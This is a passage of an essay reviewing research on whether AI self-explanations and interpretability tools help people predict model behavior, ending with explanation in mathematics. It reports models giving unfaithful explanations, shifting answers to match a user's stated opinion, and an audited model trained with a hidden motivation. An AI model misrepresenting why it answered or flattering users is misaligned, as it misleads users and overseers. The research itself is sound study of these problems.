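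To measure how often this happens, the researchers had AI models write up to ten altered questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer the explanation implied for each question and set aside those for which it implied none. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of general knowledge, the models gave the implied answer about 80% of the time. To check the method, the researchers also made models defend answers the models had not chosen. These explanations pointed to the right answer only 38% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary explanations of the same kind.

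They also asked people to judge how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. The correlation between plausibility and successful prediction was about 0.02, so a reader who finds an explanation convincing has learned almost nothing about whether it will mislead them about the model. Better writing does not necessarily help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), AI observers predicted a model's answers better from a stock phrase pointing to the most influential sentence in a text than from a more fluent rewrite.

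A success rate of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because an observer who assumes that the model will usually answer correctly can do much better than chance without reading any explanation. Later studies therefore run the test twice and subtract:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For example, suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease. An observer sees the patient's details and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answers for 20 similar patients. Without an explanation, the observer predicts 14 correctly (70%). With an explanation that stresses the patient's age, the observer predicts 17 correctly (85%), a gain of 15 percentage points.

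Some researchers then divide the gain by the largest possible gain. Here the observer could have gained at most 30 points, so the explanation produced half of the possible gain. A rise from 50% to 65% would also be a gain of 15 points, but only 30% of the possible gain. If an explanation misleads the observer, the gain is negative.

### What AI observers gain and what people gain

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with both AI systems and people as observers. They altered each question in seven ways. Three sets of altered questions came from AI models that could change the question freely, and the other four followed fixed rules:

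- replace a key term with a related one, so that a question about outrunning a car becomes one about outrunning a sports car
- change a word of quantity, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- add a background fact
- deny something the question takes for granted, for instance by supposing that France has a president and no king

Explanations improved a weaker AI judge's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger AI judge's by about 15. The stronger judge already predicted fairly well without them, so it had less room to improve.

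Twenty-eight people took the same test on 50 of the questions, each with all seven alterations. Hong and Roth told them to predict what a "robot" would answer, not what the right answer was. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which might be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The human results give only weak support to Hong and Roth's conclusion that self-explanations help people anticipate what a model will do, and much better evidence that explanations make people more confident.

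The participants also wrote down how they had made their predictions. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion that the model then applied to the altered question, and badly when an explanation contained a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer. One explanation, for instance, compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant reasonably assumed that police work is dangerous, but wrongly predicted that the model would count it as dangerous.

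It is unclear why the AI judges gained so much more than people did, but part of the reason may be that the judges could decline to guess. On one kind of altered question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time before it saw explanations. This is worse than a coin toss, so some of its later improvement may come from guessing more often. The AI judge was also a poor stand-in for the participants. Its predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would have matched half the time.

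Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that AI observers can also predict well without using the explanation. They asked AI observers to predict the labels that a classifier gave to texts, such as "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon" for a biography. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so an observer who always chose the correct label would score 50%. On several sets of texts, the observers scored above 70% before they had seen any explanations or examples of the classifier's work. They were apparently solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations then changed few of their predictions.

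One remedy is to replace the labels with names like "Class 1" so that observers can't rely on what they already know. But when Poché and colleagues did this, the highest-scoring explanations only revealed which label each number stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked. A high score from an AI observer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would give a person any understanding.

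### Errors about the nearest change

Sara's lender needed a search program to find that 5,000 more in income would have got her the loan. A language model can state such a change without a search program. For example, it might write that it would have classified a patient as being at low risk of heart disease if his blood pressure had been 110.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such statements are true. They gave seven models three small prediction tasks, such as judging from people's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. That task had only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and see exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the model to alter a case so that its answer would change, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

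The alterations nearly always changed the answer, but they were usually much larger than necessary. In one task, OpenAI's o3 judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and then had to alter the house so that its answer would change. In 46% of the cases where it needed a more expensive house, it chose the largest one available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms. Anyone could have guessed that o3 would put that house above $1.5 million, and the example doesn't show at what point o3's answer changes.

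When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of changes that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the seven models. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only about 15% of the time. If Sara's lender had used such a model, it might have told her that 2,000 more in income would be enough, and she would have applied again and been refused.

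Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning that one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, wrote before answering. In the 30 samples they read, the model compared the sizes of different changes correctly but never tried to predict its own answer. It often treated the question as being about another system that it couldn't examine. Explicit instructions to predict its own behavior raised its success rate on the house-price task only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest this is unsurprising, because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

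### The case for self-explanations

Harry Mayne also led a study with more encouraging results, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, where the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Most of the cases came from real records on topics such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and income. Five other AI models acted as observers.

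Every model's explanations improved observers' predictions. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

This might only show that any sensible explanation helps, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Among the GPT-5 models, self-explanations delivered 35.9% of the possible improvement and the substitutes 31.7%. The other model families showed slightly smaller differences in the same direction. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may well be right, but an outsider's explanation still provided most of the benefit.

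Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its answer must have depended partly on who would die, despite the principle it gave.

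Mayne's two studies test different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In the later study, an observer who learned that a patient's age mattered could use this to predict the model's answer for a much younger patient. In the earlier study, the model had to state the exact point at which its answer would change. Linnemann and Michels distinguish between whether one thing depends on another and how much it does. The same distinction applies here, because a model's account of itself can be a useful guide to which factors matter even when it is unreliable about how much they matter. The newer models may also be better at explaining themselves.

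The later study also used an easy kind of case, because a patient record contains only a handful of features and an explanation can identify which of them mattered. Open-ended prompts have no such list. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behavior on open-ended prompts and found that explanations from models without special training did not improve AI observers' predictions.

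### Training models to explain themselves

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to improve explanations by training a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They rewarded reasoning that let another AI correctly predict the model's answer to an altered question.

In some of their experiments, they planted a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. The altered question was the same one without the hint. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and gave reasons about the donut. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but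 was adjusting its answer to match the user's view. A reader can predict from this what the model would answer without the hint.

Hase and Potts used a score that combines how often the observer detects a hint's influence with how often it correctly reports that there was none. An observer who never suspects a hint gets zero. Simple accuracy would have been misleading because, on one set of questions, hints changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, so that observer would be right 65% of the time while missing every changed answer. Training raised the score by 35 points. On one set of questions, the observer caught 12% of the answers changed by a hint before it was trained and 87% afterwards.

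They also trained models on ordinary altered questions, for instance with "most" changed to "least", but accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, an observer who saw only the model's original answer, without its reasoning, improved as well, so even this small gain did not come from better explanations. Training seems to have made the answers more consistent and so easier to predict.

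The difference between the 35 points and the two points is informative, even though they are not on the same scale. A planted hint is one cause that the researchers know about in advance, and a single sentence is enough to reveal its influence. An answer to an ordinary question can depend on many things. An explanation helps with altered versions of the question only if it states a general rule that the model really follows, and there may be no short rule of this kind. Models that had learned to report hints did not get better at ordinary questions. Even for hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57.

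These experiments show that a self-explanation often contains some information about what a model's answer depends on, especially when there are only a few possible factors or one dominates. But the large gains in prediction were all for AI observers. The only one of these studies that measured the gain for people found an improvement of two points.

### The feeling of understanding

The jump in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants fits Frank Keil's finding that people often overestimate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments that he and Leonid Rozenblit published on this in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from one to seven. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing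 the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for procedures such as cooking pasta, or for movie plots. So people seem to overestimate their grasp of causal mechanisms the most, and understanding why requires that grasp.

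The participants discovered their mistake by trying to explain something, which a person who only reads an AI's explanation never has to do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI might also strengthen the illusion because people may feel they already know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that something similar could happen in science. According to *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), they examined illusions about the depth of understanding and the breadth of exploration. Scientists who rely on AI might believe that they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, and that they have considered every promising hypothesis when they have considered only those that suit their AI tools.

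Experiments on AI explanations show that people can feel they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, some with added text by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system and how much they trusted it. But these are self-ratings, which would have risen in the same way if the text had been fluent nonsense that people believed.

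*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared people's ratings of how well they understood an AI with their ability to predict its decisions. Participants saw explanations of the AI's decisions and then predicted what it would decide in 20 new cases. The explanations were fully correct for some participants and only 70% or 55% correct for others. Among those with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Those with 70% and 55% correct explanations predicted much less accurately, but 40% and 37% of them, respectively, still thought they understood. Higher ratings went with more accurate prediction only among participants who had fully correct explanations and also predicted well, so people who had misunderstood the AI could not tell this from their own sense of understanding.

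Superhuman reasoning makes this problem worse, because people then can't easily check the answer either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered problems they couldn't check themselves. They also rated whether each explanation they saw helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to arguments for the answer that a model had written afterwards, independently of the original reasoning, and the lowest to the reasoning the AI had actually written on its way to the answer. The more convincing people found the explanations, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers.

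The results are better when readers can check the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw only the AI's answers, they agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and avoided the AI's mistake in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The explanations helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, perhaps because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to solve it, but people still went along with more than half of the wrong answers.

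### What people can do once the AI is gone

The participants in these experiments could still see the explanation when they made their judgments. If understanding is an ability to handle new cases without help, we also need to know what people can do later, on their own. Several experiments on learning have measured this, but they used explanations of facts and methods rather than of a model.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people at European universities use an AI to clarify an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle. Some used a standard chatbot, and the others used one of three versions designed to make them think. Those with the standard chatbot learned the least but rated their understanding highly.

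*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) reports a similar outcome from an experiment in an algorithms course. Students gained more confidence in their learning from generative AI than from one of the two other kinds of support, but they did worse on a quiz after using it than after using either of the others. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which students who practiced with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse on an exam without it and did not realize that they had.

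Other studies measured only performance. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly chose which students in a course on mathematical proofs would get AI support first. These students scored higher on homework while they had the support, but showed no detectable advantage on a later exam without AI. One student said the AI made them more confident that they had solved a problem correctly, but not entirely more confident about new problems, which suggests that not everyone mistakes success with AI for the ability to solve new problems.

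The largest of these studies is *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), with 1,222 participants in three randomized experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants who had AI help did better at first, but after losing it 10 to 15 minutes in, they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

These results do not show that reading an explanation does harm. Many participants could get the AI to do the work for them, so they may have learned less just because they practiced less, and giving up depends partly on motivation. But people who can always ask an AI to explain the next point are in much the same situation.

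How an AI gives help seems to matter a great deal. In the 2025 experiment that the same paper summarizes, high school students who had practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they had to work alone, but the decline was smaller with a version that guided them like a tutor. Eleftheriou and colleagues found the largest learning gains with a version of their system that gave hints, which left learners something to work out, and participants' frustration did not rise in proportion. Another version presented explanations as if they came from the student's future self. It took more effort to use, but people's ratings of their own understanding came closest to what they had actually learned. The ranking of the versions is tentative because each group had only about 20 people.

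## What interpretability tools reveal about dependence

GPT-5.2 gave a principle as its reason for not swerving, yet it swerved when the men and women switched places. A model's explanation of its own answer is more output from the model, and it can omit what the answer depended on. Interpretability tools are meant to avoid this problem by reading or changing the model's internal activity.

### Three ways to read activations

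A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update each list in turn, drawing on the earlier tokens, and the model uses the final numbers to choose the next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. Researchers can record all of them, but nobody can make sense of thousands of raw numbers by looking at them.

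A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

activation ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each s is how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder is trained on many activations to find the patterns, with a penalty for inaccurate sums and another for using too many patterns. Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6), and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We could write the activation as 1.2 times the first pattern plus 1.6 times the second, but the autoencoder would use twice the third, because that takes only one pattern. An AI system then reads passages in which each pattern is strong and labels the pattern, for example "legal contracts".

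An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods at auditing, in which an investigator looks for something researchers have deliberately hidden in a model.

A natural-language autoencoder, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text without needing a question, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the text mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

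If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must carry much of the activation's information. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards the text for being faithful, though they found that the texts became more informative anyway. Some texts also contain inventions. One, for example, referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

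### Why reading is not enough

All three tools only read activations, so what they find may correlate with a model's answer even if the answer doesn't depend on it, just as a barometer's reading correlates with storms that don't depend on it. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" while a feature labeled "Italy" is strong. The answer may depend on the feature, or the word "Colosseum" may have produced both by separate routes.

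Activation patching can help settle this. Researchers run the model on the Colosseum sentence and save its activations. Then they run it on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model now answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", its answer depends on the activation they replaced.

This comes close to Woodward's definition of an intervention. The replacement overrides whatever the Eiffel Tower sentence would have produced at that point, leaves the sentence and all earlier steps unchanged, and can affect the answer only through the activation. Researchers can also switch off part of the model, or "steer" it by adding or subtracting a pattern. All these methods can show dependence directly, because they test what happens when one thing changes.

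A change in the answer does not show which information mattered, because the saved activation may carry information about Italy, ancient buildings and tourism all at once. If the answer stays the same, other parts of the model may have made up for the change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, its smallest units. Switching off one neuron may therefore change nothing, even if that neuron normally helps.

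### A coding error and its cause

Researchers can also intervene on the prompt, as the engineer did by erasing the marker from the chest X-ray. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues did this on a large scale and then tested whether tools that only read activations would have revealed the same causes. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), ran a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behavior, edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

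One prompt asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that calculates

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down to a whole number. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left everything else alone, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

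Further edits showed more about what the mistake depended on:

| Version | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to say what each parameter does | 73% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |

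Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggest instead of on the arithmetic, mainly when both names suggested limits. Someone who has seen these figures can reasonably guess that new names such as "highest" and "lowest" would probably cause many errors, while "size" and "start" would cause few. Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth would lead us to look for this kind of understanding, which here came entirely from interventions.

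### Testing the tools on thousands of edits

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The claim about renaming the parameters "a" and "b" is true, since errors fell by more than 80 points. A claim about the comment would be false, because errors fell by only about 14 points. The request to look for bugs lowered errors by about 44 points, so a claim about it would be left out.

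An AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the three tools up to five times. Its score was how often it would give a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro either, and Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools still gave no improvement when the researchers allowed more tool calls, showed more of each tool's output, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions, or repeated the test on another model.

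The predictors did make some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's texts contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between programs that can generate text and programs that can't. Opus therefore lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%, rightly, for the chance that Gemma would change its recommendation.

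In other cases, by contrast, the autoencoder's texts led Opus to a wrong prediction. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would not change which channel Gemma looked up. The texts and the choice of channel both concerned streamers, but the choice did not depend on xqc's fame.

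Across all the claims, the natural-language autoencoder had little net effect on Opus's accuracy. It tended to make Opus predict that an edit would have no effect, so accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The researchers also found that the autoencoder's texts nearly always described both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it caused. But the texts Opus consulted stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could tell from the conversation. Opus often had both facts but not the connection between them, like the father whose son ate the peanuts.

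This is strong evidence about three tools that read activations, but not about interpretability in general. The researchers did not let the predictors patch activations, steer the model or edit the prompt, because doing so would mean running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also point out that nobody knows the highest achievable score, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. Perhaps activations don't contain enough information about causes, and researchers need to examine the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how one layer's activations lead to the next. Or the information may be there, and researchers need better tools to extract it.

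All the predictors were AI systems. People might benefit more, because they would probably predict worse from the conversation alone and so have more room to improve. But Hong and Roth's participants gained far less from self-explanations than the AI judges did.

The test is also somewhat artificial, since anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens. Interpretability tools would be most useful for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had detected that it was being tested. The researchers reasonably regard failure on checkable questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

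### Where the tools have helped

For one audit, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors with a natural-language autoencoder identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data behind it. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

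Karvonen and his colleagues explain the difference by what the investigator has to find. Researchers who plant a secret in a model often leave behind a concept that doesn't fit the context. For instance, an auditor can look for a word that a model has learned to keep secret by searching its activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The randomNum case had no such out-of-place concept. The words "max" and "min" were visible in the script, and the difficulty was seeing that they mattered and the rest of the script did not.

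Comparing two versions of a model can also make some features stand out. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how a team compared a model before and after training that had made it misbehave. The team started with the features whose activity differed most between the two versions.

Some researchers use the tools mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural-language autoencoders helped Anthropic trace this to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and his colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary for such discoveries. They described this behavior and three others to two older Claude models without revealing the causes.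 For every behavior, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. The tool could still help researchers find out which guess is right, but it can't do so reliably if it only reads a model's activations without changing them.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a better approach, in which researchers first change something and measure the effect on the model's output. They can then use activations to find out which internal representations carried the effect. The paper also reports that reconstructing a model's activations more accurately does not necessarily mean reconstructing its behavior more accurately. This matters for natural-language autoencoders because their training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations. The paper's evidence so far comes from one setting and one kind of intervention.

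### Training a model to predict its own behavior

Karvonen and his colleagues also used the CHIVE experiments to train models. They showed models their own answers along with claims about possible edits, and trained them to say whether each edit would change their behavior. They then tested the models on a different problem, in which a user describes a quarrel and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, said in every case that it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of the cases where it was not. On new claims about unexpected behavior, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

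The trained models might have learned to detect something inside themselves, or only to recognize patterns that an outsider could also learn. To find out, the researchers trained two models on the same data about one of them. The other model predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The researchers therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations. The researchers suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the behavior is as varied as in their experiment.

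Yes-or-no answers don't explain a behavior, and a person who doesn't suspect the parameter names wouldn't think to ask about them. So the researchers also trained models to write out the causes of their behavior and the edits that would demonstrate them. These explanations helped weaker AI observers predict the model's behavior, but made the strongest observers worse at it. They contained specific, confident predictions about what would happen after each edit, which were often wrong, and the strongest observers could already work out a good deal from the conversation.

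### Readable neurons and incomplete explanations

Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, and many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so they have to pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

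In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to have spread from one meaning to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that only about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

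He calls this a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

In November, Shone and Dunlap published more systematic evidence on Anthropic's alignment blog. They examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the Gospel writer John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at what activates it, but its effect is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of their evidence comes from switching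 neurons off, which tests whether the output depends on them or is only correlated with their activity.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also switched neurons off. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. At the same level of error, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a short, accurate description, an explanation of one answer may have to combine a great many of these descriptions. Tigges and colleagues can predict quite well from such a description whether a neuron will be active in a passage, but that still falls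 short of predicting what the model will write.

Some leading teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more immediate practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. For years, Lindsey's team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable components and show how these work together. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of particular misbehavior. One reason is that this work has become more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what the models write.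 The team still does basic research, but it now also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

### From the cause of an answer to its truth

If researchers had a complete causal account of a model, and could say how any change to the prompt or the activations would affect its answer, they would often know whether to trust its answers. Gemma's statement about randomNum depended heavily on the parameter names, which have no effect on the range, so nobody should rely on it. If another model's answer changed correctly whenever someone altered the arithmetic, and stayed the same when someone renamed the parameters, that model would probably be right about the next function too.

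But the causal account alone would not settle whether an answer is true. Consider a slightly different function:

floor(random × (max − min)) + min

With 10 and 2, rounding down now gives a number from 0 to 7, so the result is between 2 and 9. If the names led Gemma to say "2 to 9" here as well, it would reach a true answer the same way it reached a false one before. To tell the true answer from the false one, we have to do the arithmetic or find other evidence about the function.

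As with the patient's pneumonia, the reason the fact is true lies outside the model. Most programmers can see from one line of code why the original range is 2 to 11. When a conclusion comes from superhuman reasoning, people may have nothing so simple to read and might hope to find the reasons inside the model. They would need a short, usable description of what the model responds to, and evidence that the description fits the subject. For example, researchers who extract a concept from the chess program AlphaZero still have to show that it matters in chess and not only in the program's calculations.

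## Understanding a theorem that an AI has proved

People can study a theorem that an AI has proved without looking inside the system, because they can read the proof. But Woodward's idea that explanations answer what-if questions does not seem to fit mathematics. We can ask what would have saved a house that burned down, because the house might have survived, but a true theorem could not have been false, so it is not obvious which what-if questions we could ask about it.

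### What-if questions in mathematics

The philosophers Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley have proposed that we can reason about impossible suppositions in much the same way as about ordinary ones. We change one mathematical fact, keep as much of the rest as we can, and work out what would follow. For example, if 17 had been divisible by 3, a teacher could have split 17 students into three equal groups. But 3 × 5 is 15 and 3 × 6 is 18, so we would also have to change other facts about multiplication, and it is hard to say how many. Unlike a proof by contradiction, which also starts from an impossible supposition, this kind of reasoning has to stop before it reaches a contradiction.

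It is often easier to vary a theorem's hypotheses, the conditions it places on the objects it covers, because we don't have to imagine anything impossible. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem applies only to exponents of at least 3. With an exponent of 2 the conclusion fails, since 3² + 4² = 5².

In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) uses a similar idea to extend Woodward's theory to mathematics. Mathematicians can't intervene on a number as they might on a barometer, but they do choose which objects to study and how to construct them, and Gijsbers counts these choices as interventions. For instance, 17 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it. If we choose 21 instead, 3 divides it, so it is not prime.

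We can try this on a simple theorem, that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Changing where the sequence starts or how large its steps are changes the sum:

| Sequence | First four terms | First plus last | Sum of four terms | Sum of n terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1, steps of 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 8 | 16 | n² |
| Start at 2, steps of 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | 20 | n² + n |
| Start at 1, steps of 3 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 11 | 22 | n(3n − 1)/2 |

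One way to prove the theorem is to write the sequence forward and then backward underneath. Each column then has the same total, the first term plus the last. There are n columns, and together they contain every term twice, so the sum is n × (first + last)/2. For the odd numbers, the first term is 1 and the last is 2n − 1, so the sum is n². The same formula gives every other entry in the table.

Another proof uses induction. The formula is right for n = 1. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². So the formula is right for every n. This proof is just as conclusive, but it helps less when we change the sequence. If we start at 2, the next term is 2n + 2 and the step from n² to (n + 1)² no longer works, so we learn that the formula fails but not what should replace it.

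Gijsbers makes the same comparison for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, an example from the philosopher Mark Steiner. Steiner held that an explanatory proof lets us see how the theorem changes as we vary the object it is about. Gijsbers adds that a proof explains only if the reader notices the general rule behind it and sees that the rule covers other cases. The proof by induction can also explain why a formula that we can check for any particular n must hold for every n.

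A critic might object that changing the sequence only gives us a different theorem. Hitchcock and Woodward measured depth by what would happen to the original object, not by how many other objects a generalization covers. But the theorem is about the sum of the terms, which depends on the starting point and the step. We can therefore treat both like the height of the stone in Galileo's law.

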